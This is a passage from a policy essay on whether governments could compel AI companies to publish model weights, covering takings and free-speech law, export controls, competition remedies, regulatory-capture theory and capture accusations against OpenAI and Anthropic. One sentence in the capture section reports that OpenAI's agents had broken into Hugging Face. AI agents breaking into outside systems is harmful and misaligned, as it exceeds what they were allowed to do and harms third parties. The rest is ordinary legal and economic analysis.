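A delay would also protect the developer's income. The invented company in the earlier example earned all of its profit in the six months before an equally good free model appeared, so a six-month delay would cost it nothing. A mandate with that delay would therefore not slow development in the way Gold wants. After twelve months, free models would probably have overtaken the company's model. Releasing it would then add little danger and little competition, though scientists could still study it. If open developers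 stopped publishing in the meantime, the year-old weights might be the best freely available, and the benefits and dangers of releasing them would be much larger.

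## Could a government lawfully compel release?

No law makes a company publish a model's weights, so no American court has ruled on one. Lawyers would have to argue from older cases about pesticides, raisins, cigarettes and encryption, so much of any answer is inference.

Congress has broad power over products sold across the country, but compelling release would almost certainly require a new statute. Upadhyay and colleagues hoped to base their analog mandate on the Export Control Reform Act. That act lets the government restrict exports, and a court would be unlikely to conclude that it also lets the government make companies publish anything.

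A company could object that the new statute took its property without payment and forced it to speak. The Commerce Department might also order the company not to make the same release.

### Trade secrets and compensation

American law protects information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors don't have it. The weights of a closed model easily fit this definition. Trade secrets don't need a human author, so the doubt about whether weights can be copyrighted doesn't matter here. But the protection lasts only while the information stays secret, so publishing the weights would end it permanently.

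The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this "takings clause" covers trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides. The agency wanted to use the data to assess competitors' products and to disclose some of it to the public.

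Whether Monsanto had a claim depended on what it could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. After 1978, the law expressly allowed the agency to use and disclose such data. Monsanto knew this and submitted data anyway to get the registration, so it had no claim. It also had no claim for data submitted before 1972, when the law did not guarantee confidentiality.

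A supporter of a release mandate would compare AI companies to Monsanto after 1978. A company that launches a model when the law already requires publication knows the terms and could have kept the model off the market if it disliked them. The argument doesn't work for models launched before the law passed, unless the company gets a real chance to withdraw them first.

Later cases weaken the comparison even for new models. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government argued that raisin growers, by choosing to sell raisins, had accepted a requirement to set aside part of their crop for the government. The Supreme Court replied that selling produce is not a special benefit for which the government may demand a waiver of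 constitutional rights. It distinguished *Monsanto* partly on the ground that raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous.

Frontier models are arguably closer to pesticides than to raisins, especially if their own developers warn that they could help people make weapons. But the pesticide law required disclosure of evidence about a hazard and generally kept manufacturing processes confidential. Weights are the product itself, and anyone with enough hardware can use them to compete with the developer. A court could therefore accept a duty to publish safety tests and still find that a duty to publish weights is a taking. No court has decided this, but under a mandate as broad as Gold's, the developer would probably have the better argument.

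Winning a takings claim would not necessarily stop the release. The takings clause requires payment, and the Court told Monsanto to seek compensation rather than an order blocking the programme. The payments could be very large. In the earlier invented example, same-day release under a permissive licence cost the developer $4.32 billion in gross profit on one model. If the Treasury had to pay a similar amount, the developer would get back the income that Gold's law was supposed to remove, and release would no longer slow development much. A non-commercial licence would reduce the loss and so, presumably, the compensation.

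### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A developer could argue that the weights are its speech and that a law cannot make it publish them.

The closest case concerns encryption. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein needed the State Department's permission to share an encryption program called Snuffle and an academic paper about it, and the department refused both, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. A district court held that the program's source code, which people can read, was speech. A panel of the appeals court agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. The panel's decision therefore never became binding precedent.

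Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, concludes that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms used to train and run a model but not its weights. Mark reasons that engineers write and discuss the algorithms, while nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one, and the weights instruct a machine rather than a person. Mark compares the weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff supervised the project, describes the analysis as a starting point and says the subject is outside its expertise.

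The comparison with object code may even be generous to developers. Henderson and Lemley point out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas weights are not. They leave the speech question open, because copyright and free-speech protection may require different kinds of human control. Mark's conclusion also relies on a sharper line between readable and unreadable code than some courts have drawn. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the appeals court in New York accepted that computer programs can be speech, though it upheld an order against posting one that unlocked DVDs.

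Other legal writers disagree about how much protection models should get. One Lawfare article argues that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to be "pure speech", which would bring the strictest review. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* treats AI systems as tools for expression, with weaker protection than speech itself. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but still recommends building free-speech protections into any permit system for weights.

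If Mark is right, a company could not resist a duty to publish weights by calling it compelled speech, but a developer could not use the First Amendment to challenge a ban on publishing them either. The argument that best protects voluntary release therefore makes compulsory release harder to defend, which leaves advocates of open weights who also favour a mandate with an awkward choice. On Mark's view, a duty to publish training code, as in Will's proposal, would raise a stronger speech objection than a duty to publish the weights alone.

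If a court did treat weights as speech, the government would have to justify the mandate. In *X.AI v. Bonta*, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, challenged a California law that makes developers publish high-level summaries of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. A federal judge in California refused to suspend the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the March ruling. The judge thought the law probably regulated commercial speech, because the summaries help customers choose between models. Under the test he applied, a law must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. He also found "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win after a fuller hearing.

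The ruling is preliminary, and it doesn't transfer well to weights, which are the product itself rather than a summary that tells customers about it. A government that wanted publication only so that outsiders could inspect a model would have to explain why access for independent auditors wasn't enough. Publication would be easier to defend as a way to spread control over AI, which auditors' access doesn't do.

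### An order not to publish

Export controls could forbid a release that a mandate requires. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a government permit to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. The department had lifted the controls by 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2026).

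Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the order was lawful. A customer who sends a prompt and reads the answer never receives the weights, the design or the source code, so the developer has arguably exported no technology. But the essay accepts that giving someone access to the weights probably is an export. Without an exception for published material, a company that published its weights would therefore have a weaker defence than Anthropic had.

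The export regulations do not cover most technology and software that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The essay links this exception to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. The exception would fairly clearly cover weights posted online under Apache 2.0. But if a licence requires everyone who passes on a copy to register the recipient, as the model licence sketched earlier does, the government could argue that further dissemination is restricted and that the exception doesn't apply. A licence that only banned commercial use would be less of a problem, because people could still share the files. This reading is an inference from the wording, and no court has applied it to a model licence.

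The exception also comes from a regulation, so the government can narrow it. The regulations already control certain files for making guns even after someone has posted them online.

US export controls no longer include a category specifically for model weights. The Biden administration created one in January 2025 for the most advanced closed models, excluding publicly released weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes. The Trump administration abandoned that policy in May 2025, and a rule effective from 19 November 2026 formally removed the category, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) presented the new rule as a way to stop foreign users from reaching advanced American chips through data centres abroad. The rule does not stop the department from sending another company a letter like the one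 Anthropic received.

If Congress passed a mandate, it could expressly state that the duty to publish overrides such letters, and a clear statute prevails over an agency's order. But Congress might well prefer to let the department block dangerous releases. The mandate would then involve a government permit after all, because the company would need official clearance before it could publish.

### Duty, condition or remedy

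A legislature could bring about release indirectly, by making it a condition of receiving a benefit or by leaving courts to order it as a remedy against companies that break competition law.

| Legal route | Whom it binds | Property objection | Speech objection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statutory duty | Every covered company | Strong for models already on sale, disputed for later ones | Undecided | The government may have to pay compensation |
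| Condition on a benefit | Companies that accept the benefit | Weak if the benefit is real and related to the release | Weak if the condition stays within the funded or exempted activity | A company can decline |
| Competition remedy | A company that broke competition law | Weaker, but free release may go too far | Probably weak | Someone must first prove a violation, which takes years |

A release requirement would meet the fewest legal obstacles as a condition of a government benefit. The pesticide case directly supports this approach. Monsanto lost its claim for the later data because it had accepted known terms in exchange for something it wanted. The government already buys similar rights. Standard defence contracts give it unlimited rights in technical data that a contractor developed entirely at public expense, including the right to disclose the data. The subsidies Hedlin wants for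 open models could work in much the same way.

The antitrust safe harbour offered in the Manhattan Institute's plan would also have a precedent. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits the damages that research partnerships face in competition cases if they notify the authorities, which then publish a notice. The Act requires far less disclosure than a release of model weights would, but it shows that Congress can offer reduced antitrust liability in return for disclosure.

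The government may decide what its money pays for, but it may not use the money to control a recipient's speech outside the funded programme. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), when it rejected a rule that organisations had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive money for fighting AIDS. If weights are speech, a grant could probably require a company to publish the model the grant paid for, but a rule that every federal contractor must publish all its models would be much easier to challenge. In practice, companies could refuse the grant or contract, and those with the most valuable secrets would have the most reason to do so.

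Courts can impose competition remedies on a company without its consent, and American courts have long ordered companies to license patents after finding antitrust violations. Bell's free licences, by contrast, were terms it agreed to in an antitrust settlement. In *Hartford-Empire v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court struck out an order that would have made makers of glass machinery license their patents free of charge, and allowed reasonable royalties instead. A judge who ordered a company to publish its model weights for free would be going well beyond that decision.

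Proving an antitrust violation is the harder problem. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that even a monopolist generally has no duty to share with its rivals. Several companies sell frontier models, so it would be difficult to show that any of them has a monopoly. Courts also tend to fit the remedy to the harm. After finding that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, a judge ordered it in 2025 to share certain search data, but only with qualified competitors. The government had filed that case in 2020, and if a case against an AI company took as long, the disputed model would probably be obsolete by the end.

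### The European Union

European law protects trade secrets, but not absolutely. The Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 leaves in place rules that require companies, in the public interest, to disclose secrets to the public or to authorities. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to run a business, but it allows proportionate limits and requires fair compensation when the state takes possessions. A European mandate would therefore face a property objection much like the American one. The speech objection would probably matter less, although no European court has considered it for model weights.

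Existing EU law contains no ready-made power to compel release. Upadhyay and colleagues wanted to use the AI Act's transparency rules, but these require developers of general-purpose models to supply documentation and a public summary of their training content, not to release the models. The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, but must protect trade secrets when it does. Compulsory licensing is no easier to use, because it mainly concerns patents, and permission to use secret weights would not give a competitor the files.

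Competition law offers the strongest precedent. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give rival makers of server software the technical information their products needed to work with Windows, and an EU court upheld the order in 2007. The court accepted that a dominant company may have to share protected information in exceptional circumstances, for example when rivals cannot compete without it and withholding it holds back new products. Microsoft had to disclose specifications to competitors on reasonable terms but did not have to publish Windows source code.

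In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the Court of Justice made it easier to challenge a refusal of access when a dominant company has built a platform for others to use. An AI company that already lets outside developers connect to its model might fall under that ruling. The natural remedy would be fair access to the service, with the weights staying on the company's machines.

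## How can a safety rule come to protect large companies?

Gold wants a release mandate because he expects other rules on AI to lead to regulatory capture. People use the term for at least four different claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

| Claim | Invented example | Usual conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A company asks for a rule out of self-interest | A large laboratory lobbies for permits because it already has the staff to obtain one | Reject the rule |
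| A rule favours established companies, whatever anyone intended | A reporting duty costs every company the same amount, and only small ones feel it | Reject the rule, or exempt small companies |
| The regulator depends on the industry for staff, money or expertise | An agency borrows its engineers from the companies it inspects | Don't create the agency, or fund it better |
| The industry weakens rules that would bind it | Lobbyists persuade a legislature to make a compulsory test voluntary | Strengthen the rule |

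Only the complaint about weakening calls for stronger regulation. The other claims mostly appear in arguments against it.

### Why a company might ask for rules

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but most later discussion of capture starts from it. Companies lack a government's power to tax, forbid and compel, and Stigler thought industries mainly want four things from that power: subsidies, control over the entry of new competitors, measures that hold back substitute products, and help in fixing prices.

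Control over entry can benefit an industry more than cash. Quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, though $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. Stigler argues that the industry preferred quotas because existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refinery.

An industry can also use regulation against another. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000-pound loads if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. An AI regulator might come under similar pressure from outside the AI industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central regulator, lists education, healthcare, law and the media among the established groups whose interests AI threatens.

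Stigler argues that voters tolerate such favours because each one costs each voter too little to be worth fighting. But a politician who refuses favours to ten large industries gains ten opponents with a strong reason to elect somebody else.

Stigler's own evidence was mixed. Truck weight limits followed the interests he identified, and were looser in states where farmers owned more trucks. But in his analysis of when states began to license 11 occupations, such as barbering and dentistry, more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant. ProMarket, the magazine of a research centre named after Stigler, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Stigler also noticed that politics often helps small companies. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they used, and the largest 3.8 per cent.

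Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how selfish and sincere support for a rule can combine. Yandle had joined a federal council in 1976 to review costly regulations, and was surprised that some industry representatives feared he would get the regulations removed. He illustrates his explanation with laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want them too, because they have no competition while the bars are shut. Politicians can then reward the bootleggers while appearing to serve only the public.

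The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies this comparison to AI, with safety campaigners as the Baptists. The comparison may help explain why a safety law passes, but it doesn't show whether the law is a good idea. A bootlegger's profit from a ban on Sunday sales doesn't change how much harm alcohol does. Anyone who makes the comparison also has to identify a bootlegger, a company that would earn more under the rule.

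### Raising rivals' costs

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors enough. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until smaller ones give up. The large company loses money first and may never recover it. If its rivals' costs rise instead, they quickly sell less, and the large company can immediately raise its price or take more of the market, even if every rival survives. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard, which might exclude rivals while costing the dominant company virtually nothing.

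The strategy is profitable if it raises the market price by more than it raises the dominant company's own average cost. Suppose, for illustration, that one company has half the market, and that a 1 per cent rise in price leads customers to buy 1 per cent less and the smaller companies to supply 1 per cent more. If a rule adds $10 to the smaller companies' cost of producing each further unit, Salop and Scheffman's formula gives a price rise of $3.33, so the dominant company gains if its own cost per unit rises by less than that. If customers were twice as sensitive to price, the price would rise by only $2.

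Many safety duties for AI wouldn't work through prices in this way. A company that has to write a safety plan pays for it once, however many customers it has, so the duty doesn't raise the cost of serving one more customer. Such a duty protects large companies mainly if it drives small ones out or discourages new ones from starting, which Salop and Scheffman also allow for.

Whether a safety rule protects large companies depends on how much compliance costs and who is exempt. In another hypothetical example, a law requires safety plans and outside audits that cost every company $2 million a year.

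| Company's yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | nothing |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $50 billion | 0.004% | 0.004% |

Without the exemption, the law could ruin the small company even if nobody meant it to. Under the exemption the small company pays nothing, and the heaviest burden, 0.4 per cent of revenue, falls on a company exactly at the threshold. That share is still a hundred times the largest company's, but it is unlikely to make a business of that size fail.

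The exemption would help less if compliance cost far more. At $50 million a year, a company at the threshold would spend 10 per cent of its revenue on compliance and might prefer to keep its revenue just below the threshold. A threshold based on computing power instead of revenue could also apply to a start-up that had trained a large model but not yet sold anything.

Delay also hurts companies, though it doesn't show up in a compliance budget. Stigler cites a finding that gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6 per cent more than gas sold within a state, because of the expense and delay of federal reviews. A company waiting for a permit for its only product would suffer more than one with twenty products already on sale.

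A rule can favour large companies and still be worth having. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a new medicine safe and effective far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules in 2010 to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the business. Someone who objects to an uneven burden still has to weigh it against the harm the rule prevents.

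### Dependence and weakening

An agency that regulates a technical industry needs people who understand the technology, and many of them work for the companies it regulates. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, describes policymakers who know they lack expertise and seek it from dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. An agency that relies on these companies can come to see things as they do, even if nobody takes a bribe.

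Writers on capture often quote a frank letter that Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, sent to a railway president in 1892. Olney advised him not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the new federal railway regulator. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and that it would increasingly take the railways' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that the letter shows only what one man with a stake in the matter predicted. Someone would have to study the commission's decisions to find out whether he was right.

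Any AI regulator risks becoming dependent on the companies it regulates, but a legislature could reduce that risk without abolishing the regulator. It could fund technical staff of its own, or limit how soon officials may take jobs in the industry. However, good engineers are expensive, and some would refuse a post that restricted their next one.

Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which companies cause rules to be weaker, or less strictly enforced, than the public interest requires. They think this accounts for most of the recent alarm about capture in the United States. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking agencies declared that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Carpenter and Moss also suggest that companies can unite more easily behind weaker rules, which save all of them money, than behind barriers to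 entry, which help some and hurt others. If that holds for AI, companies lobbying together are more likely to seek weaker rules, while a few large companies lobbying separately are more likely to seek barriers to entry.

### What a charge of capture has to prove

Carpenter and Moss, who want to counter fatalism about regulation, think people diagnose capture far too readily. They ask anyone alleging capture to set out a view of the public interest specific enough to be proved wrong, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry had a motive isn't enough, nor is showing that it benefited, because nearly every rule makes somebody richer.

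The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this definition exceptionally demanding because the public interest is hard to identify. The complaint is fair, since companies rarely write down that they mean to harm the public, and a strict test will therefore miss some real cases. But under a looser test, almost any rule that a large company could accept would count as capture.

According to Carpenter and Moss, the closest American case is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled the routes and fares of interstate airlines. Stigler observed in 1971 that the board had not allowed any new trunk airlines (major long-distance carriers) since its creation in 1938. In 1975 a Justice Department official told a Senate hearing that regulators with broad discretion had generally used it to favour the companies they were supposed to regulate. Congress began removing the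 board's controls in 1978 and later abolished the board.

Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss write that proof of the industry's intent and influence "remains elusive". It is also an imperfect precedent for AI safety rules, because the board's power over entry was economic regulation. It is most relevant to proposals for a government permit, since an agency that can refuse permits can keep newcomers out for decades.

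The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also decides whether companies may sell a product, but its record is different. No new drug can go on sale in the United States until its maker shows the agency that it is safe and effective. As Peltzman says, this requirement favours large companies. But the studies that Carpenter and Moss collected found that capture of the FDA was far from complete, because many checks limited the industry's influence. A permit system can therefore burden small companies more than large ones without the regulator simply serving the large ones.

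Companies can also come to like a rule they never wanted. The American textile industry challenged limits on cotton dust, which damages mill workers' lungs, and lost in the Supreme Court in 1981. A decade later the economist Kip Viscusi noted that the large companies, having paid to comply, no longer asked for changes. He presumed they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support or the general difficulty of changing American laws could explain the rule's survival equally well. Viscusi's explanation is plausible, but even if he is right, the barrier was a side effect of a rule the industry had tried to stop.

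Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a rule less useful than it could be, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the rule or replaced it entirely. In the book's conclusion, they say that most and perhaps all regulatory systems are weakly captured, but they suspect that strong capture is far less common. A critic who wants to scrap an AI safety rule because of capture therefore needs to show that the capture is strong.

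### Studies of AI policy

Thomas Metcalf argues in "AI Safety and Regulatory Capture" (*AI & Society*, 2025) that AI safety rules are unusually prone to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* reports his reasons: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, he also describes the harms and injustices that captured rules could cause.

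These are good reasons to watch an AI regulator closely, but they don't show which form capture will take. A company that knows more than its regulator can use that advantage to weaken a rule as easily as to turn it against competitors. Drug companies also know more about their products than the FDA does, yet the FDA's record suggests that this advantage needn't lead to strong capture.

The most detailed evidence on AI comes from *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, for which Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and other civil society groups. Most of the experts were American, and none then worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. The interviewers showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

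| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by framing regulation as a gift to China | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence on academic research, for example through funding | 10 |
| Managing information, such as withholding details of models | 9 |
| The status of technology executives and engineers | 7 |
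| Influence on the media | 7 |

Some interviewees also said that government can depend on companies, which sometimes pay for posts that have no other funding, including posts for technical staff. One, a former congressional staffer, thought that extra technical expertise in Congress made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That could indicate capture or just better-informed lawmaking, depending on whether the extreme proposals were any good.

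Most feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers had no market position to defend because they had not yet made money from their products. That reason is much weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic have large businesses selling access to their models. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. This is still a strong argument about companies that want to build frontier models, but it doesn't apply to a small company that adapts someone else's model.

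Most of the interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. They disagreed about what it should achieve and named 14 goals, but only preventing harm came up in most interviews. This disagreement makes it hard to meet Carpenter and Moss's demand for a clear account of the public interest.

The study is more useful for the range of mechanisms it identifies than for measuring how much influence companies have. Its counts record how often experts mentioned a channel, and the researchers chose their small sample partly for convenience. Excluding company employees avoided one bias, but they are the people who best know what the companies want. The interviews took place before most of the AI laws now in dispute existed, so they can't show whether those laws protect large companies.

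A later study, AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and searched for them in 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. It found 249 cases that fitted a pattern. This suggests that journalists often reported corporate influence around these events, but an incident can fit a pattern without changing any rule, and coverage of four prominent events reveals little about the less publicised work of writing and enforcing regulations.

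## Who has alleged regulatory capture, and on what evidence?

Accusations of regulatory capture usually come after the head of a large AI laboratory asks for regulation. The critics, who often have a stake in lighter rules, say the real aim is to keep competitors out. OpenAI and Anthropic have both faced this charge since 2023, and the evidence for it has varied a good deal.

### Altman asks for permits

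On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he would set up an agency to issue and revoke government licences for AI work above a certain scale of capability. He added that the rules shouldn't hold back small companies or open-source developers, and OpenAI wrote a week later that models below a significant threshold should need no such licence.

That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture. He argued that if their warnings worked, a few companies would end up controlling AI. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and now runs an AI venture fund, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather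 not compete with open source.

LeCun and Ng both inferred the motive for regulation from its expected effect, which was to keep out competitors. That effect was plausible, since the Civil Aeronautics Board had kept out new long-distance airlines. Altman's exemption would have protected a small developer, but probably not Meta, the company most likely to publish a model above the threshold, so LeCun had reason to worry about his own employer's plans. Hassabis said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. His case shows that some of the fear was sincere, but it doesn't establish Altman's motive.

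Better evidence appeared in June 2023, when Time published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials the year before. OpenAI argued in the paper that the AI Act should not treat general systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves, and the draft that the European Parliament approved did not treat them that way. OpenAI had lobbied for lighter duties in Europe before its chief executive called for a permit system in Washington. This is evidence of a company weakening a law that would bind it, which is a different complaint from LeCun's.

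OpenAI then dropped the permit idea. In March 2025 it asked the White House to override state AI laws, and in May Altman told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". By June 2026 its position had changed again. In a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI wrote that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must set the rules, and in September Reuters reported that the company was pushing for mandatory national safety rules.

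The changes roughly follow the politics. Congress seemed keen on regulation in 2023, the new administration was hostile to it in 2025, and by September 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and several states had passed laws that a federal law might replace. This explanation is a guess about motive, but it fits the sequence better than a steady plan to shut out rivals.

### Sacks turns on Anthropic

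David Sacks began criticising Anthropic while he was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) traces his charges to a podcast in May 2025, on which he said the company's concerns were legitimate but hyped beyond the evidence, and that he suspected "an agenda". In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay about his hopes for the technology and his fear of it. Sacks responded by accusing the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

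Anthropic had supported state regulation a month earlier by endorsing SB 53, a California law on safety disclosure by frontier developers. But Sacks produced no evidence that it had done so to hurt start-ups.

Clark called the attack perplexing. Amodei replied at more length in a statement on 21 October, writing that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million a year, and that Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard. The exemption is his best point, because the law's heaviest duties do not apply to the companies Sacks said he was defending. The point about customers is weaker, since Anthropic sells to start-ups that build products on Claude and would lose few of them if a rule burdened start-ups training rival models.

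LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys". He sat on the board of Microsoft, which agreed a month later to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. His opinion of the company's character is also not evidence of how SB 53 affects competition.

By July 2026 Sacks had widened the charge to cover open models. ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports his argument that treating Chinese open models as tainted by theft would stop American developers from building on them. He named Cursor and Thinking Machines, two American companies that had built on Kimi K2.5. It is clearer in this version than in the October 2025 one how Anthropic would benefit, because Anthropic competes with products built on those models.

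### "A DMV for AI"

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were moving far too slowly for the technology. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists testing before release among the measures he expected to appeal to both parties.

In August, Sacks attacked a related idea for an AI body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. He said that Amodei and Hassabis were behind it, and that calling it self-regulation was "a total fig leaf" for an agency that would test and approve models. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said that federal regulators take years to approve new drugs and aircraft, that similar delays for AI would let China win, and that the system would become "pure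 regulatory capture".

The comparison with drugs and aircraft is weak evidence about how long the wait would be. Drug trials take years largely because doctors have to follow patients. British and American government testers had a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills about a week after Moonshot announced the model. That assessment covered only one kind of danger, though, and the release didn't depend on the result. An agency with too few testers could still build up a queue, which would favour established companies. Sacks has a sound reason to worry, but he was predicting the behaviour of an agency that didn't exist yet.

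### What Amodei asked for in the autumn

"We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, proposes three steps. In the first, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step alone. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable.

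In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) explains that the American government might have to issue antitrust waivers for this. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, including China's. Altman agreed the same day that the industry should "pace the frontier", and Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* quotes his promise that OpenAI would also admit evaluators.

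The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), came out on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's planned stock market listing. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) points out that this was weeks before Democrats were due to take control of Congress. The essay moves from voluntary steps to legislation and sets out five principles. The last column below is an inference about competition, based on what each principle requires.

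| Principle | What the law would require | Likely effect on competition |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, as well as before release; disclosure of serious incidents | Mostly a fixed cost, heaviest for the smallest company covered |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by an agency or by bodies it licenses, with power to block release, training or internal use | Delay hurts a company with one product most |
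| Embedded evaluators | Access like an employee's for evaluators from government or licensed private bodies | Another fixed cost, and influence for whoever supplies the evaluators |
| Waiting period | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to improve its successors; the agency could extend this | Mainly slows the companies in front |
| Safety standards by capability | Power to block training or deployment of a model whose safeguards don't match its abilities | Binds the leaders first, and later anyone who catches up |

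Of the five principles, the waiting period fits the theory of capture worst, because it applies mainly to whoever has just trained the strongest model, and a company that wanted to hold back its rivals would be unlikely to choose such a rule. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier. The other four principles could all raise a challenger's costs, particularly since the rules would also cover companies close to the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

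Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January 2027, transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and began testing a 14-day wait before a new frontier model is allowed to help with research on its successor. A sceptic on X, quoted in a hostile column on the conservative site Hot Air, suggested that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether that is true, but evaluators with access to Anthropic's internal plans could.

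### "So you can form a cartel"

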